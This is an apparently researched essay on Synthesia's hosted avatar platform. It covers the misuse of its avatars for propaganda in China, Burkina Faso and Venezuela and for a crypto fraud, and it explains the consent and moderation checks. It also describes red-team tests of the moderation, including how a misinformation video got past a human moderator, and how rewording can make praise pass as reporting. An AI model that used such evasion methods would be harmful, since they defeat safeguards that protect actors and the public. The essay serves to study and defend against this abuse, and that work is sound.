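# Synthesia's closed, hosted platform as a way to limit harm from AI avatars

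## Why Synthesia kept its technology on its own servers

Synthesia is a British company that sells software for making videos without a camera. A customer types a script into a web page and chooses an avatar, a computer-generated likeness of a person. Within minutes, the software produces a video of the avatar speaking the script. Four AI researchers and entrepreneurs with ties to University College London, Stanford, Cambridge and the Technical University of Munich founded the company in London in 2017. One of them, Victor Riparbelli, is its chief executive.

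Synthesia sold dubbing to video professionals before it turned to avatars, Riparbelli recalled on The TED AI Show's *How AI digital doppelgängers could change the way we communicate* (2024). It took an advertisement in which David Beckham speaks English and made versions in which he appears to speak other languages. The professionals liked this but didn't need it. Trainers, marketers and salespeople inside large companies badly wanted video, because nobody read their slide decks and they had no practical way to film, translate and re-film everything in them. Their alternative to an avatar was text, so an imperfect avatar was good enough.

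Synthesia offers stock avatars to all customers, using either a paid actor's likeness or a face that the company generated. A custom avatar belongs to one customer and shows a consenting real person or an AI-generated face. In late 2024, making a custom avatar of a real person took three or four minutes of footage, which could come from a webcam or a phone. The same kind of technology can produce a deepfake, which is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. A deepfake differs from a custom avatar mainly in that the person shown never agreed to it.

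Who holds the model, the trained program that generates the pictures, also matters. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) call a model open when anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and then run and alter it without the developer's oversight. A closed model stays with its developer, and users reach it only through a website or a programming interface. Synthesia's platform is hosted, so its models stay on its servers and customers receive only the finished videos.

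### Consent, control and collaboration

The founders' motto for handling the risk of misuse was consent, control and collaboration. *Navigating the complexities of content moderation*, by the company's head of corporate affairs and policy (Voica, 2024), presents these as decisions from "day one". Consent meant that Synthesia would never clone a person who had not agreed to it. Control meant moderating requests before a video was made, whereas social media platforms moderate content after someone has posted it. Collaboration meant working with other companies, policymakers and outside groups on shared rules. In February 2023, for instance, Synthesia helped launch a framework for synthetic media from Partnership on AI (2023), an industry and civil society group, alongside Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok.

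Voica was looking back over seven years, but Synthesia had given an earlier account in 2022. It told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that it had decided "early on" to screen all content before releasing it to clients, and that it did not allow the reenactment of anyone without explicit recorded consent. It rejected the idea of an internet platform as a town square where anything goes, and cited Riparbelli's essay "A Framework for Ethical Synthetic Media" for its approach to ethics. It also described its AI as proprietary and built in-house, though Synthesia (2026) acknowledged that this is no longer true of everything on the platform. In its early rules, the company barred scripts about politics, religion or gambling for stock avatars, partly because the real actors whose faces they use might not want to be associated with those subjects.

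By February 2023, Synthesia's website carried a stronger-sounding promise. According to The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media*, the company said it would not offer its software for public use and would review all content before its "trusted customers" published it. The same article put the price of the service at as little as $30 a month, so the public could buy it. "Not for public use" more likely meant that nobody would get the software itself, and that anything they made with it would be reviewed first.

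Synthesia's *Launching a new framework for Responsible Practices for Synthetic media* (2024), a post for the framework's launch in the same month of 2023, is more exact, describing an "on-rails" product in which "customers don't get access to the underlying AI technology". Synthesia's *Acceptable Use Policy* also prohibits users from reverse engineering, copying or modifying the service.

Synthesia does not seem to have published a statement that it considered releasing its model weights and decided against it for safety reasons. Readers have to piece that argument together from what the company says about consent and control, and from people who have made the same argument about AI in general.

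### What a host can do that an open developer cannot

Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford makes the general case for hosting in *Structured Access* (2022). A developer who hosts a model can let people use it without giving them a copy. Releasing the model file allows every use of it, because no partial release enables only the good ones. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They released the model but withheld the code that produces text. Users could not run the chatbot without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had a complete working version.

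Keeping the technology on its own servers lets a company like Synthesia refuse to make a video. Every script has to reach those servers first, so a classifier or a human reviewer can stop it there. A developer that releases its model openly can include a filter, but users can remove it once they have downloaded the model. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, compare two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers and blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names. Researchers later got some explicit images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion four months later as an open model, with a licence and a filter that users could switch off by editing the code. Versions of it became effective tools for making sexual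 images of particular people.

A host can also demand consent. Synthesia starts work on a custom avatar of a real person only after checking that the person in the footage is the one requesting the avatar and agrees to it. Riparbelli told Fortune (2024) that nobody could take a YouTube video and clone its subject on the platform. With an open image model, by contrast, Hawkins and colleagues report that a user can reproduce someone's likeness with as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a good consumer computer. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small add-on to reproduce one face and leaves the large model unchanged. No host checks whether the subject agreed. Hawkins and colleagues found no reference to the subject's consent in the model descriptions they examined.

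A host can also require a login, link each video to the customer who ordered it, and ban that customer. Shevlane points out that a developer whose software runs on other people's machines has no direct way to monitor or police its use.

When a company releases a model for others to run, the control it loses most completely is the ability to change its mind. After propagandists had used its avatars, Synthesia stopped ordinary accounts from making news-like videos, and the new rule applied to every such account. Stability AI tried a comparable restriction but could not enforce it. In November 2022, three months after its first release, it brought out Stable Diffusion 2.0, having filtered adult content out of the training data. Users who wanted that content kept using the old version. On Civitai, a large site for sharing adapted models, Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 variants of the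 first generation with an adult-content tag, compared with 186 of the second.

Those 186 are also evidence that an open developer can limit abuse. Filtering the data seems to have made the second version much less useful for abuse, although Kamachee and colleagues say other changes to the model may have contributed. They also describe a method that kept image models from relearning explicit content through up to 2,500 steps of further training, and Shevlane lists ways to encrypt weights or make a model break when someone alters it. But these measures only make abuse harder for a user who works unobserved and has unlimited time. If one of them fails, the developer cannot fix it in copies people already have.

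Observation should matter most to people who need to stay hidden. In *AI Propaganda Factories*, a summary of his research at King's College London, Olejnik (2025) argues that hosted services suit covert operations poorly because the host's security staff can notice the pattern, slow or shut down the operation, and then publicize it. He expects serious propagandists to run open models on their own machines. He showed that small open models running on a laptop can keep up a political persona through long exchanges while another model scores their output.

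Olejnik tested text models, not avatars, and an early avatar case points partly the other way. The operators of the pro-Chinese campaign that The Record described used a commercial host, and an outside research firm, Graphika, identified the avatars. Graphika explained the choice of host by saying that such actors use whatever is most readily available. A host's ability to detect an operation is useful only if the host looks for the right thing.

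### Riparbelli's claim about open-source deepfakes

In Synthesia's *On Regulation of Synthetic Media* (2023), Riparbelli wrote, without giving figures, that almost all misuse of deepfake technology came from open-source projects rather than commercial products. His example was DeepFaceLab, free software that swaps one face for another in a video.

He had a point about DeepFaceLab itself. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) calls it the most popular generator of non-consensual intimate images. The paper reports that DeepFaceLab's creators built MrDeepFakes, a pornography site with more than a billion views by 2023, to encourage people to use the code.

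Since then, much of the activity has involved adapted image generators. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 downloadable models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022. One user had uploaded 975 of the models. The people depicted included an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of about 2,000 deepfake models examined more closely, 96% depicted women. The same seems to be happening with video. Kamachee and colleagues searched three adult Reddit forums for the names of ten popular open video models, and about 86% of the hits were for two families, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stable Video Diffusion.

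This evidence supports the direction of Riparbelli's claim but does not prove "almost all". The studies count models, downloads and search results, not harmful videos. Hawkins and colleagues looked only at sites that distribute downloadable models, so they could not have found closed ones. The research also concentrates on sexual images and would mostly miss fake news bulletins or fake investment pitches. The misuse of Synthesia's avatars that The Record described was propaganda.

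Riparbelli's distinction between open source and commerce is even weaker. Ding and Suresh count around 200 "nudifying" programs, which remove the clothes from people in uploaded photographs, and more than 1,700 paid services that make deepfakes to order. Open models supply much of the underlying technology, but businesses sell the results, and their customers may never use a model directly. Riparbelli could more safely have said that most known sexual deepfakes depend on open models at some stage.

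### Objections to the case for hosting

If open tools are already available, one company's restraint may change very little. Removing models has a poor record against people who organise. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment processors and new regulation, but users archived more than 5,000 of them and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, another model-sharing site. Kamachee and colleagues, who describe this case, nevertheless reject this "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They draw a comparison with piracy, citing a study which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though determined users could still find the material. Obstacles like this deter casual offenders, and many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill.

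This argument holds up reasonably well for teenagers, but less well for state propagandists or professional fraudsters, who can pay for skill and will put up with inconvenience. Synthesia can fairly claim only that it did not add a good avatar model to those already available.

Keeping a model on a server also does not limit harm by itself. A host can correct itself in a way that Stability AI could not, but only if it wants to. Elon Musk's company xAI runs its AI system, Grok, as a closed model and deliberately allowed Grok's video generator to produce explicit material. In November 2025 Kamachee and colleagues found that this generator accounted for 12.7% of the adult discussions in their Reddit sample, although relative to ordinary use its share was smaller than those of the leading open models. Then, in late December, users applied Grok's image editor to photographs of real people, and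 at the peak it produced 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. xAI had every power that a careful host relies on, but its controls were too weak to prevent this. According to an NBC News report that Kamachee and colleagues cite, Musk's social network X limited some of these images after a backlash, but Grok would still make them.

Synthesia loses control of a video once a customer downloads it, because the customer can then trim it, caption it and post it anywhere. Synthesia conceded in its post on the framework that digital fingerprinting and the methods for removing it are in an endless cat-and-mouse game. The company therefore relies heavily on moderation when a video is created, the last point at which it can be sure of stopping it. Judging a video at that stage is difficult because a reviewer sees the script but has to guess how the video will be used. Riparbelli conceded on The TED AI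 Show that this arrangement would seem strange in older software, since nobody expects PowerPoint to refuse to make a slide or holds Microsoft responsible for a manifesto that a killer typed in Word.

Hosting also makes one company the judge of what its customers may say. Synthesia restricted news content because it had become too difficult to manage, and so lost work by charities and citizen journalists that Riparbelli admired. Shevlane takes this worry about concentrated power seriously, and answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules that hosts apply. He adds that open release does not give the public this authority either, because each user can do as they like with the model but has no say over what others do with it.

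Synthesia's motive is harder to establish, because it also had commercial reasons to keep its technology on its own servers. The avatar models are a large part of what it sells. Telecompaper's *Synthesia revenue grows 94% to USD 113.2 million in 2025* also reports a loss before tax of $69.9 million for that year, and a company in that financial position would very likely have kept its models private whatever it thought about deepfakes. The ban on copying and reverse engineering protects both the safeguards and the trade secrets. Shevlane acknowledges that commercial factors partly explain why OpenAI hosted GPT-3, his leading example. Synthesia is open about having both motives. Its case study, as summarised in Partnership on AI's *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation*, describes the aim as a business model that is both sustainable and ethical.

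The company replies that caution serves the commercial interest of a firm like itself. The post on the framework argues that a business funded by corporate subscriptions needs trust, rather than the engagement that advertising depends on. Voica (2026), in *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0*, adds that consumer products need guardrails for a nearly infinite range of situations, while Synthesia's customers mostly make training, sales and support material inside organisations with rules of their own. Riparbelli insists that strictness has drawbacks. The company gives up the free publicity of celebrity satire, and he has wondered aloud whether it leaves an opening for less scrupulous competitors.

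Synthesia's corporate customers give it a commercial reason to be strict, since a bank or a manufacturer has good reason to avoid a supplier whose presenters turn up in propaganda. But this doesn't explain why Synthesia chose to host its technology in the first place, because both safety and profit favored hosting from the start. The incentive also comes only from corporate customers. In 2023, a $30 subscriber did not have to be a corporation, and strangers whose faces or savings are at risk are not customers at all.

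## Propaganda and fraud made with Synthesia's avatars, 2021 to 2024

Propagandists could hire human presenters before they could rent avatars. In June 2021 the research firm Graphika described an influence operation in Pakistan that used commercial script readers to narrate fake news reports. In late 2022 its analysts came across two Synthesia avatars appearing as news anchors in pro-Chinese videos, and at first assumed they were hired actors. Over the next few months, people found other Synthesia avatars supporting a military government in West Africa, praising Venezuela's economy and posing as the head of a cryptocurrency business.

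### Wolf News

The two anchors appeared in a pair of short videos under the logo of Wolf News, a media company that probably never existed. According to Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, the videos came from Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese spam operation, which promoted them on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Graphika had been exposing the operation since 2019. One video accused the US government of responding to gun violence with "hypocritical repetition of empty rhetoric". The other said the world economy needed China and the United States to cooperate. The English was full of grammatical mistakes, and none of the videos Graphika identified had more than 300 views.

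To identify the anchors, the analysts used reverse image search and found the same man and woman in marketing videos unrelated to China, speaking English, Arabic, Romanian and Spanish. In an advertisement for freight broker services, the man introduced himself as Mr. Cruise and said he was an avatar. The analysts then found both faces in the catalogue on Synthesia's website, under the names Jason and Anna, and called the match almost certain. Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes* reports that Riparbelli took full responsibility for the lapse and that the company banned the subscribers behind the videos.

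This method worked because customers share the stock avatars, so anyone who doubts a presenter has a fair chance of finding the same face in an unrelated advertisement. If a custom avatar appeared only in one customer's videos, there would be far fewer other videos to find.

### Burkina Faso

The public heard about the Burkina Faso videos slightly before the Spamouflage ones, although Spamouflage had used the avatars first. In January 2023, clips spread on WhatsApp of American-sounding avatars addressing the people of Burkina Faso, where Ibrahim Traoré had seized power in a coup the previous September. One avatar introduced herself as Alisha, a pan-Africanist, and urged the country to support "the authorities of the transition". In a second clip, several avatars read the same script.

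VICE's *Someone Made AI Videos of 'Americans' Backing a Military Coup* (2023) confirmed that the clips came from Synthesia, but could not establish who had made them. Some Twitter users blamed the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, without evidence. Synthesia knew from its records which customer was responsible and banned that customer, but Riparbelli would not give VICE the name, so people in Burkina Faso still did not know who was behind the videos.

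Nobody can count views on WhatsApp. One clip reached a wider audience on Twitter after Lauren Blanchard, an Africa specialist at the US Congressional Research Service, shared it and said she did not know its origin. Ibrahima Maiga, a political scientist who had posted in support of the new regime, put the other on Facebook. He told VICE that he hadn't known it was AI-generated, and he seems to have deleted his post soon after VICE got in touch. Tracy Harwood, a professor of digital culture at De Montfort University, said she would be surprised if anyone fell for the videos. If Maiga was telling the truth, his account is a small piece of evidence against her view.

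One of the avatars in the clips had also appeared in a video on Synthesia's YouTube account, where it said that the company's moderators made it "impossible to spread misinformation, disinformation or obscenity" with its software.

### House of News

The Venezuelan videos drew a much larger audience. In February 2023 a YouTube channel called House of News Español began posting what looked like American news reports, in English with Spanish subtitles. In one, an avatar named Noah looked into whether Venezuela was as ruined as the media had claimed. The video lasted less than two minutes, and roughly half of it showed a mobile phone on which someone described package holidays in Spanish. It had 270,000 views when VICE reported on it, about 900 times as many as the most-viewed Wolf News clip. Another video, with more than 100,000 views, was about the opposition leader Juan Guaidó's alleged spending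 of $150 million. UKTN's *UK startup's generative AI tools used for Venezuelan propaganda* quotes a presenter as saying that Venezuelans "do not actually feel there is any opposition to the government".

Minor pro-government personalities shared the clips on Twitter and TikTok as favourable foreign coverage. State television hosts then played them on air directly from tweets. Adrián González runs Cazadores de Fake News, the Venezuelan fact-checking group that first drew attention to the videos. He told VICE that the broken English hardly mattered because the intended Venezuelan audience would not notice it. According to The Star's *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials*, the state channel VTV showed a clip boasting about the income from a baseball competition, although there were no official figures for it. Its presenter said that people in the United States were talking about the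 numbers.

So the YouTube view counts understate how many people saw the videos, though they don't measure how many believed them. Nisos, an American investigations firm, concluded in *Venezuelan Marketing Specialist Behind AI-Generated Journalists Linked to Known Disinformation Network* (2023) that the channel had no significant influence. It also named the channel's likely operator, a marketing specialist called Pablo Jose Navas. The best evidence is that Navas published a video about the baseball competition several days before House of News posted one with some of the same wording and the same sales statistics. The resemblance Nisos saw between two logos is much weaker evidence.

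Navas's employer had held contracts with a state mining company, but Nisos found no direct tie between the channel and the government. President Nicolás Maduro mocked the suggestion of a tie. International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm* nevertheless says that the Venezuelan government was using the avatar, a stronger claim than González or Nisos could make.

Synthesia at first did not tell VICE whether the videos broke its rules. Shortly after VICE published its article, a spokesperson said that the company had banned the user and was urgently reviewing its moderation. UKTN repeats a statement to the Financial Times that Synthesia banned the user as soon as it learned of the videos. Both accounts can be true only if Synthesia had already banned the user but not yet told VICE. Synthesia also reported the channel to YouTube, which took the content down.

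### The chief executive of Maxpread

In April 2023 California's financial regulator ordered five businesses to stop selling investments that supposedly used AI to trade cryptocurrency. One was Maxpread Technologies, which promised at least 0.6% a day, enough to multiply an investment nearly ninefold in a year if the returns were reinvested. California DFPI's *DFPI Launches Sweep of Investment Fraud Claiming Ties to Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes how the company paid investors with other investors' money, as in a Ponzi scheme, and used an AI-generated chief executive reciting a script to try to hide who ran it.

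The announcement does not say whose software produced this executive. Bitcoinist reports that the regulator identified it as an avatar called Gary, built on Synthesia's site, that advertised Maxpread's profitability in a YouTube video. It is unknown how many people watched the video or invested because of it, and neither account mentions any action by Synthesia. Synthesia had told Ofcom the year before that its terms prohibited fraud.

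Another business in the same sweep, Harvest Keeper, hired a human actor to play its fictitious chief executive. Maxpread could have done the same, so the avatar was convenient for the fraud but not necessary.

### Why these videos got through

The propaganda videos used stock avatars, and Gary was very probably one too. The paid actors behind stock avatars had agreed to let Synthesia copy them and to let its customers write their lines, so a consent check could not reveal that they would have refused these scripts. Synthesia therefore had to rely on moderation, and the scripts were hard to moderate. Riparbelli told VICE that the Burkina Faso scripts contained no explicit language and needed "deep contextual understanding". A filter can catch slurs or sexual terms, but a call for solidarity with a transitional government contains neither. Maxpread's video must have been even harder to distinguish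 from legitimate work, since executives promoting their companies are among Synthesia's normal customers.

Synthesia had strict rules but few people to enforce them. In early 2023, its website banned all political content. The company also promised to review every video, and anyone could become a customer for $30 a month. Popular Science reported that the moderation team had four people, while Riparbelli told VICE that the company had tens of thousands of customers. With several thousand customers for each moderator, software must have done nearly all the screening, or much of it did not happen.

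Outsiders discovered every one of these cases, but they could only find videos that Synthesia's moderators had not stopped. Riparbelli complained on The TED AI Show that people would always judge the company by the one video that got through. The cases prove that determined or lucky customers could get propaganda past the moderators in 2022 and 2023, but they don't show how often the moderators succeeded in stopping it.

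### New rules on news and politics

Synthesia responded by banning the customers it had caught and allowing only enterprise accounts to make videos about news and current affairs. These are business subscriptions whose operators' identity Synthesia says it verifies. Its spokeswoman Laura Morelli told the AFP news agency that it would ban anyone pretending to be a journalist or to have breaking news.

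Voica (2024), in *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia*, announced a similar rule for politics. From 10 October 2024, political content required both an enterprise account and a custom avatar. Voica argued that verification would deter anonymous users and that a custom avatar would make it clear who was behind a message. The rule also fixes the problem of consent, because campaigners have to supply a face of their own, and a stock actor's likeness should no longer be used to campaign for a government.

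The rule is in one respect more permissive than the old one, since the website had previously said that Synthesia did not tolerate political content at all. Under that ban, anyone could make a political video if a moderator missed the script. The new rule also requires the account and the avatar to qualify, but only if the moderation system recognizes the script as political. A House of News script that passed as tourism promotion would still get through.

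In *Political Content*, a Synthesia help page, Diaz-Gomes explains that a stock avatar may currently describe political history and theory in a neutral tone but may not give opinions. It can't call John Doe one of the greatest leaders in history, but Diaz-Gomes suggests saying instead that he "is commonly regarded as one of the country's great leaders". Synthesia also asks for verifiable information, which is a real restriction, but a competent propagandist could still learn from these examples how to make praise sound like reporting.

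Diaz-Gomes allows enterprise customers to deliver political opinions through "synthetic" avatars as well as avatars of real people. Voica's announcement had mentioned only avatars based on an enterprise user's own voice and likeness. A synthetic avatar's face belongs to no real person, so viewers cannot use it to identify who is speaking. Synthesia may know who the customer is, but viewers have to rely on the customer to disclose it.

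### What the rules cost legitimate users

The news rule shut out the charities and citizen journalists whose work Riparbelli had admired. On The TED AI Show he also recalled a video on a divisive subject that a big newspaper had treated as propaganda. Synthesia checked the facts and found nothing false, but he conceded that the way the video presented them might still have steered viewers towards a belief. He did not identify the video, so outsiders cannot check his judgement. But the story explains why Synthesia chose a crude rule, since moderators who confirm that every sentence in a video is true must still decide whether the whole is propaganda.

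The political rule restricts some harmless speech. Diaz-Gomes lists the date of a state election, a reminder to enrol and "get out and vote" as things that only a custom avatar on a corporate plan may say. A small charity that wants to tell people when the polls open therefore needs an enterprise contract. GZERO Media (2024) gave the ordinary prices as $22 and $67 a month, with custom pricing for enterprises.

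The rules also work poorly for the journalists with the most reason to use an avatar. Someone reporting on a repressive government may want an avatar as a presenter because showing their own face is dangerous, yet Synthesia asks that person to prove their identity and buy a business subscription. Past abuse by anonymous users gives Synthesia good reason to distrust them, but it has no obvious way to tell a frightened reporter from the people who made the Burkina Faso clips.

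Synthesia's restrictions also affect some customers whose videos aren't political. In 2026 Voica acknowledged that the company still over-enforced its rules and made reducing false positives a priority. Riparbelli accepts being "overly restrictive" for now, and thinks society might take a different view in ten or fifteen years.

### The actors

The actors learned what their avatars had said after the videos were already public. In October 2024 the Guardian published an investigation into their experiences. Futurism's *People will think I am involved in the coup* summarises the investigation and quotes Mark Torres, a creative director in London who had modelled for Synthesia, in its title. Torres had just seen a clip in which his likeness promoted military rule in a country he had not known existed. That description fits the Burkina Faso videos. He said he had never felt so violated in more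 than 20 years in the creative industry.

Dan Dewhirst, a British actor, accepted Synthesia's offer in 2022, when work was scarce. In 2023, the news site Semafor found his avatar speaking with an American accent in the Venezuelan videos. He told the Guardian that he was furious, that the episode had damaged his mental health, and that he may have lost clients. In a statement through Equity, the actors' union, he called for "cast iron safeguards". International Business Times reported that the investigation found the platform alarmingly easy to misuse.

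Synthesia replied that it explains its terms of service, technology and safeguards to actors at the start of a collaboration, and admitted that its systems might not be perfect. This answers the charge that it had tricked anyone into being copied, but it doesn't fully answer Dewhirst, because the safeguards were part of what the actors had agreed to. According to International Business Times, the company had assured them that nobody would misuse their likenesses, so an actor who relied on that assurance hadn't consented to the misuse that occurred.

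Futurism reports that models were offered thousands of dollars for one day of filming. *Synthesia launches talent experience program* (Voica, 2025) describes the arrangement as a flat fee for a three-year licence and announces several additions to it. Synthesia set aside $1 million of its shares to give options to actors it selected because customers liked their avatars or because its marketing had featured them. The options vest monthly over up to four years. Actors in the programme can also give feedback on company practices.

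All stock-avatar actors can withdraw at any time, after which Synthesia deletes the avatar. Customers may not use stock avatars in paid social media advertising, and they need a separate release before broadcasting a video. These protections are useful, especially the right to withdraw, but withdrawal applies only to new videos and would not have removed the House of News videos from people's phones. Synthesia awards the shares for popularity, so they do not compensate actors for the use of their faces in propaganda. The measures also do not give actors a right to approve scripts, which would be impractical for a service that promises a video within minutes. Synthesia now sometimes uses stock avatars with AI-generated faces, which avoids harm to actors but would not make propaganda less effective.

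### Misuse since 2024

Documented misuse of Synthesia's avatars from 2025 or 2026 is hard to find. In June 2026, the entry *Synthesia* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, listed the Chinese, Burkinabe and Venezuelan cases and nothing later than February 2023. The new rules may have worked, but the database could also be missing recent cases. It does not list Maxpread under Synthesia's name, and it gives the Burkina Faso case a much higher number than the other two, which suggests that somebody added it long afterwards. Recent misuse may also be harder to spot, because avatars have become more lifelike since Graphika mistook Jason and Anna for actors.

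Fake newscasts continued in Venezuela. In 2026 Cazadores de Fake News, the group that had exposed House of News, uncovered a network of 30 YouTube channels whose presenters praised the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez. Caracas Chronicles' *The Network of Fake News Sites Amplifying Delcy* (2026) reports that the channels had more than 47.5 million views, which the operators gained by paying for YouTube advertisements. The presenters were more than 20 human actors living in Argentina, hired through an agency. AI was probably still involved. The network's websites published 11,391 articles in a month, more than a small team could have written, and the investigators suspect that software produced them.

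## How the checks work and what tests of them found

### Accounts and consent

Anyone who wanted to make another House of News in 2026 would first have to become a Synthesia customer, and the company asks the least of people who pay nothing. According to Synthesia's *AI Governance Practices*, a visitor can order a free video without signing up or entering a credit card. Synthesia watermarks free videos by default, while paying customers choose whether to watermark theirs. The company describes no identity check for paying customers on ordinary plans.

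*Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report* (Voica, 2025) says that enterprise customers go through "extensive security checks" but does not explain what a customer has to show. A propagandist may also have a real business. The man Nisos suspected of running House of News was a marketing specialist, and a marketing agency could probably prove its identity without revealing what it planned to publish.

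In 2023 Synthesia could trace the Burkina Faso clips to a customer account, but an account holder may have given a false name. The company says in *Our commitment* that it is still building a system to trace every piece of content to an identity.

Customers must also pass a consent check to make a custom avatar. To make one from a photograph, the customer uploads the picture and records a short video in which they read out a passcode and say they understand that their likeness will become an avatar that can generate videos. The passcode should prevent anyone from using an old interview as consent, because the person in it never spoke the code. According to Synthesia's *Photo Avatars Content Moderation*, moderators confirm that the photograph and the video show the same person and that the consent is explicit and informed. They reject recordings that look edited or replayed, or in which the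 person seems confused or coerced. They also reject avatars of celebrities, historical figures and dead people.

This check covers the making of the avatar but not what it says afterwards. An employee can share their avatar with colleagues, who may keep making videos with it after the employee leaves the company. In *Avatar Policy Foundation*, Diaz-Gomes says the employee can withdraw this access or have the avatar deleted at any time, although existing videos remain. Diaz-Gomes also advises companies to appoint someone to approve scripts, but that person need not be the employee whose avatar is used. So an employee might not learn what their avatar had said until the video was out, as happened to Synthesia's actors.

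### How a script gets through

Synthesia's software can warn customers about a script before they request a video. Farley writes in *Guide to Content Moderation* that automated classifiers check the script once a customer clicks "Generate", and that flagged scripts go to a human moderator. The moderators work around the clock. They consider the video's topic, purpose and type of avatar, according to Diaz-Gomes in *Understanding Synthesia's Manual Review Process*.

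Synthesia says in its *Content Moderation FAQs* that adding a disclaimer or promising to use a video only internally will not change a moderation decision. This is in some tension with the claim that moderators weigh a video's purpose, but it makes sense because Synthesia cannot see where a video goes after a customer downloads it.

In the process that Farley describes, moderators see only what the software has flagged, so they can't catch what it misses. This means Voica (2026) can't be quite right to argue, in *Why we're partnering with Cinder*, that software and people each catch what the other might miss. If the software flags a share *f* of harmful scripts and moderators wrongly release a share *h* of those, the share that gets through is (1 − *f*) + *f* × *h*. For example, if the software flags 95% and moderators release 2% of those, 5% of harmful scripts get through because the software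 didn't flag them, and another 1.9% because moderators released them by mistake.

Moderators directly help honest customers by releasing videos that were flagged by mistake. They also help stop harmful videos indirectly, because a company with people to review false alarms can set its software to flag more. Under the partnership named in Voica's title, Cinder, which makes moderation tools, is supplying a software agent that rechecks every decision the classifiers make. If that includes approvals, the agent could catch harmful scripts that no moderator would have seen.

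### One script, two avatars

Synthesia's rules separate prohibited content, which no avatar may deliver, from restricted content, which a custom avatar may deliver but a stock avatar usually may not. The restrictions are meant to protect the actors on whom the stock avatars are modeled.

Diaz-Gomes's *Medical Advice and Information* gives the example of an imaginary Dr. Sarah Chen, who introduces herself and offers to explain how her clinic diagnoses and treats type 2 diabetes. The rules require Synthesia to reject this script if the clinic submits it with a stock avatar on an ordinary plan. Synthesia can approve the same script with a custom avatar of Dr. Chen, who has agreed to make these statements.

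The medical information is the same in both videos, but with the custom avatar, a real person has agreed to vouch for it and no actor has to pose as a doctor. Synthesia leaves it to the customer to make sure that any claimed qualifications are accurate. The company checks Dr. Chen's face but doesn't verify her medical degree, so an untrained person could call herself a doctor and still pass the consent check using her own face.

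Political opinions require an enterprise plan as well as a change of avatar. The table shows how the current rules apply to four scripts, including a political one from Diaz-Gomes.

| Script | Stock avatar, ordinary plan | Custom avatar, ordinary paid plan | Custom avatar, enterprise plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen is often used to manage pain | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Dr. Chen explains how her clinic treats diabetes | Rejected | Allowed | Allowed |
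| A proposed law is clearly discriminatory | Rejected | Rejected | Allowed |
| This treatment will cure your condition | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

Enterprise customers have had some extra freedom with stock avatars too. An older and fuller set of rules, in Diaz-Gomes's *Disagreeable Content*, lets them use a stock avatar to discuss treatments and prescription drugs, but not to give testimonials. The same rules restrict advice on how to recognise a banking scam, so a small charity could not have a stock avatar warn pensioners about fraud. That seems too strict a way to protect actors from controversy, since few of them would object to the message.

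### Rejections, appeals and bans

A customer whose script fails gets a notice and an email with a general reason. Farley explains in *How does Synthesia moderate content?* that the company withholds the details because they would help people work around its policies. Yet Synthesia also publishes sample rewordings and comments on scripts before customers submit them. It can't easily avoid sharing such information, because honest customers need it to fix their scripts, even though dishonest customers can use it to disguise theirs.

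Paying customers can appeal. Synthesia reviews the appeal separately from the original decision and answers within 48 hours. Someone who orders a free video that breaks the rules never receives the video or an explanation.

After several rejections, Synthesia sends a final warning, and one more rejected script leads to a permanent ban. Its *Final Warnings Guidance for Policy Violations* doesn't specify how many rejections count as "several". While an appeal is pending, the warning stands but the company takes no further action. Synthesia has banned accounts sooner for some offences. Voica reported in 2024 that it banned accounts that attempted bullying or harassment and gave no refunds for videos that broke its rules.

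### The month-long test in 2024

That report came from a red-team test, in which invited testers try to make a system break its own rules. Synthesia had run such tests internally, but in mid-2024 it brought in outside specialists in moderation and threats for the first time. Two experts from the firm Risky Business Solutions spent a month on the platform. One was a former analyst at the US National Security Agency, and the other had worked on influence operations for the US Air Force.

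Their attempts included polarising, news-like political videos and promotions for dubious cryptocurrencies, the same kinds of material that had got through in 2022 and 2023. Voica says Synthesia blocked all of these. But a video with COVID-19 misinformation got through because a human moderator released it by mistake after the software had correctly flagged it. Synthesia asked the experts to try the same subject again, and nothing more got through.

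The error is an instance of the *f* × *h* term above, and better software alone would not have prevented it. It is also unsurprising, because Synthesia's moderators reviewed nearly 793,000 items in 2024, or about 2,200 a day. By then the company had assigned 10% of its staff to trust and safety, a large change from early 2023, when it had four moderators.

The experts also found two rejections that would have confused an honest customer. In one, Synthesia refused a factually accurate video about current affairs and cited its misinformation policy. The relevant clause of that policy bars organisations other than news organisations from using stock avatars for media reporting, whether or not the content is accurate. Synthesia had introduced an appeals process shortly before Voica wrote about the test.

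Voica does not say how many scripts the experts submitted, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. The post is still useful because the company admits a specific mistake by its own moderator, which makes the rest of the post easier to believe.

### The CAMLIS test

The next test, which was larger and had numerical results, took place in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, organised it with a US government partner, which Synthesia identifies as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 30 testers had scored highest among 457 people in an online qualifying exercise. They tested systems from Synthesia, Meta, Anote and Robust Intelligence, which is now part of Cisco.

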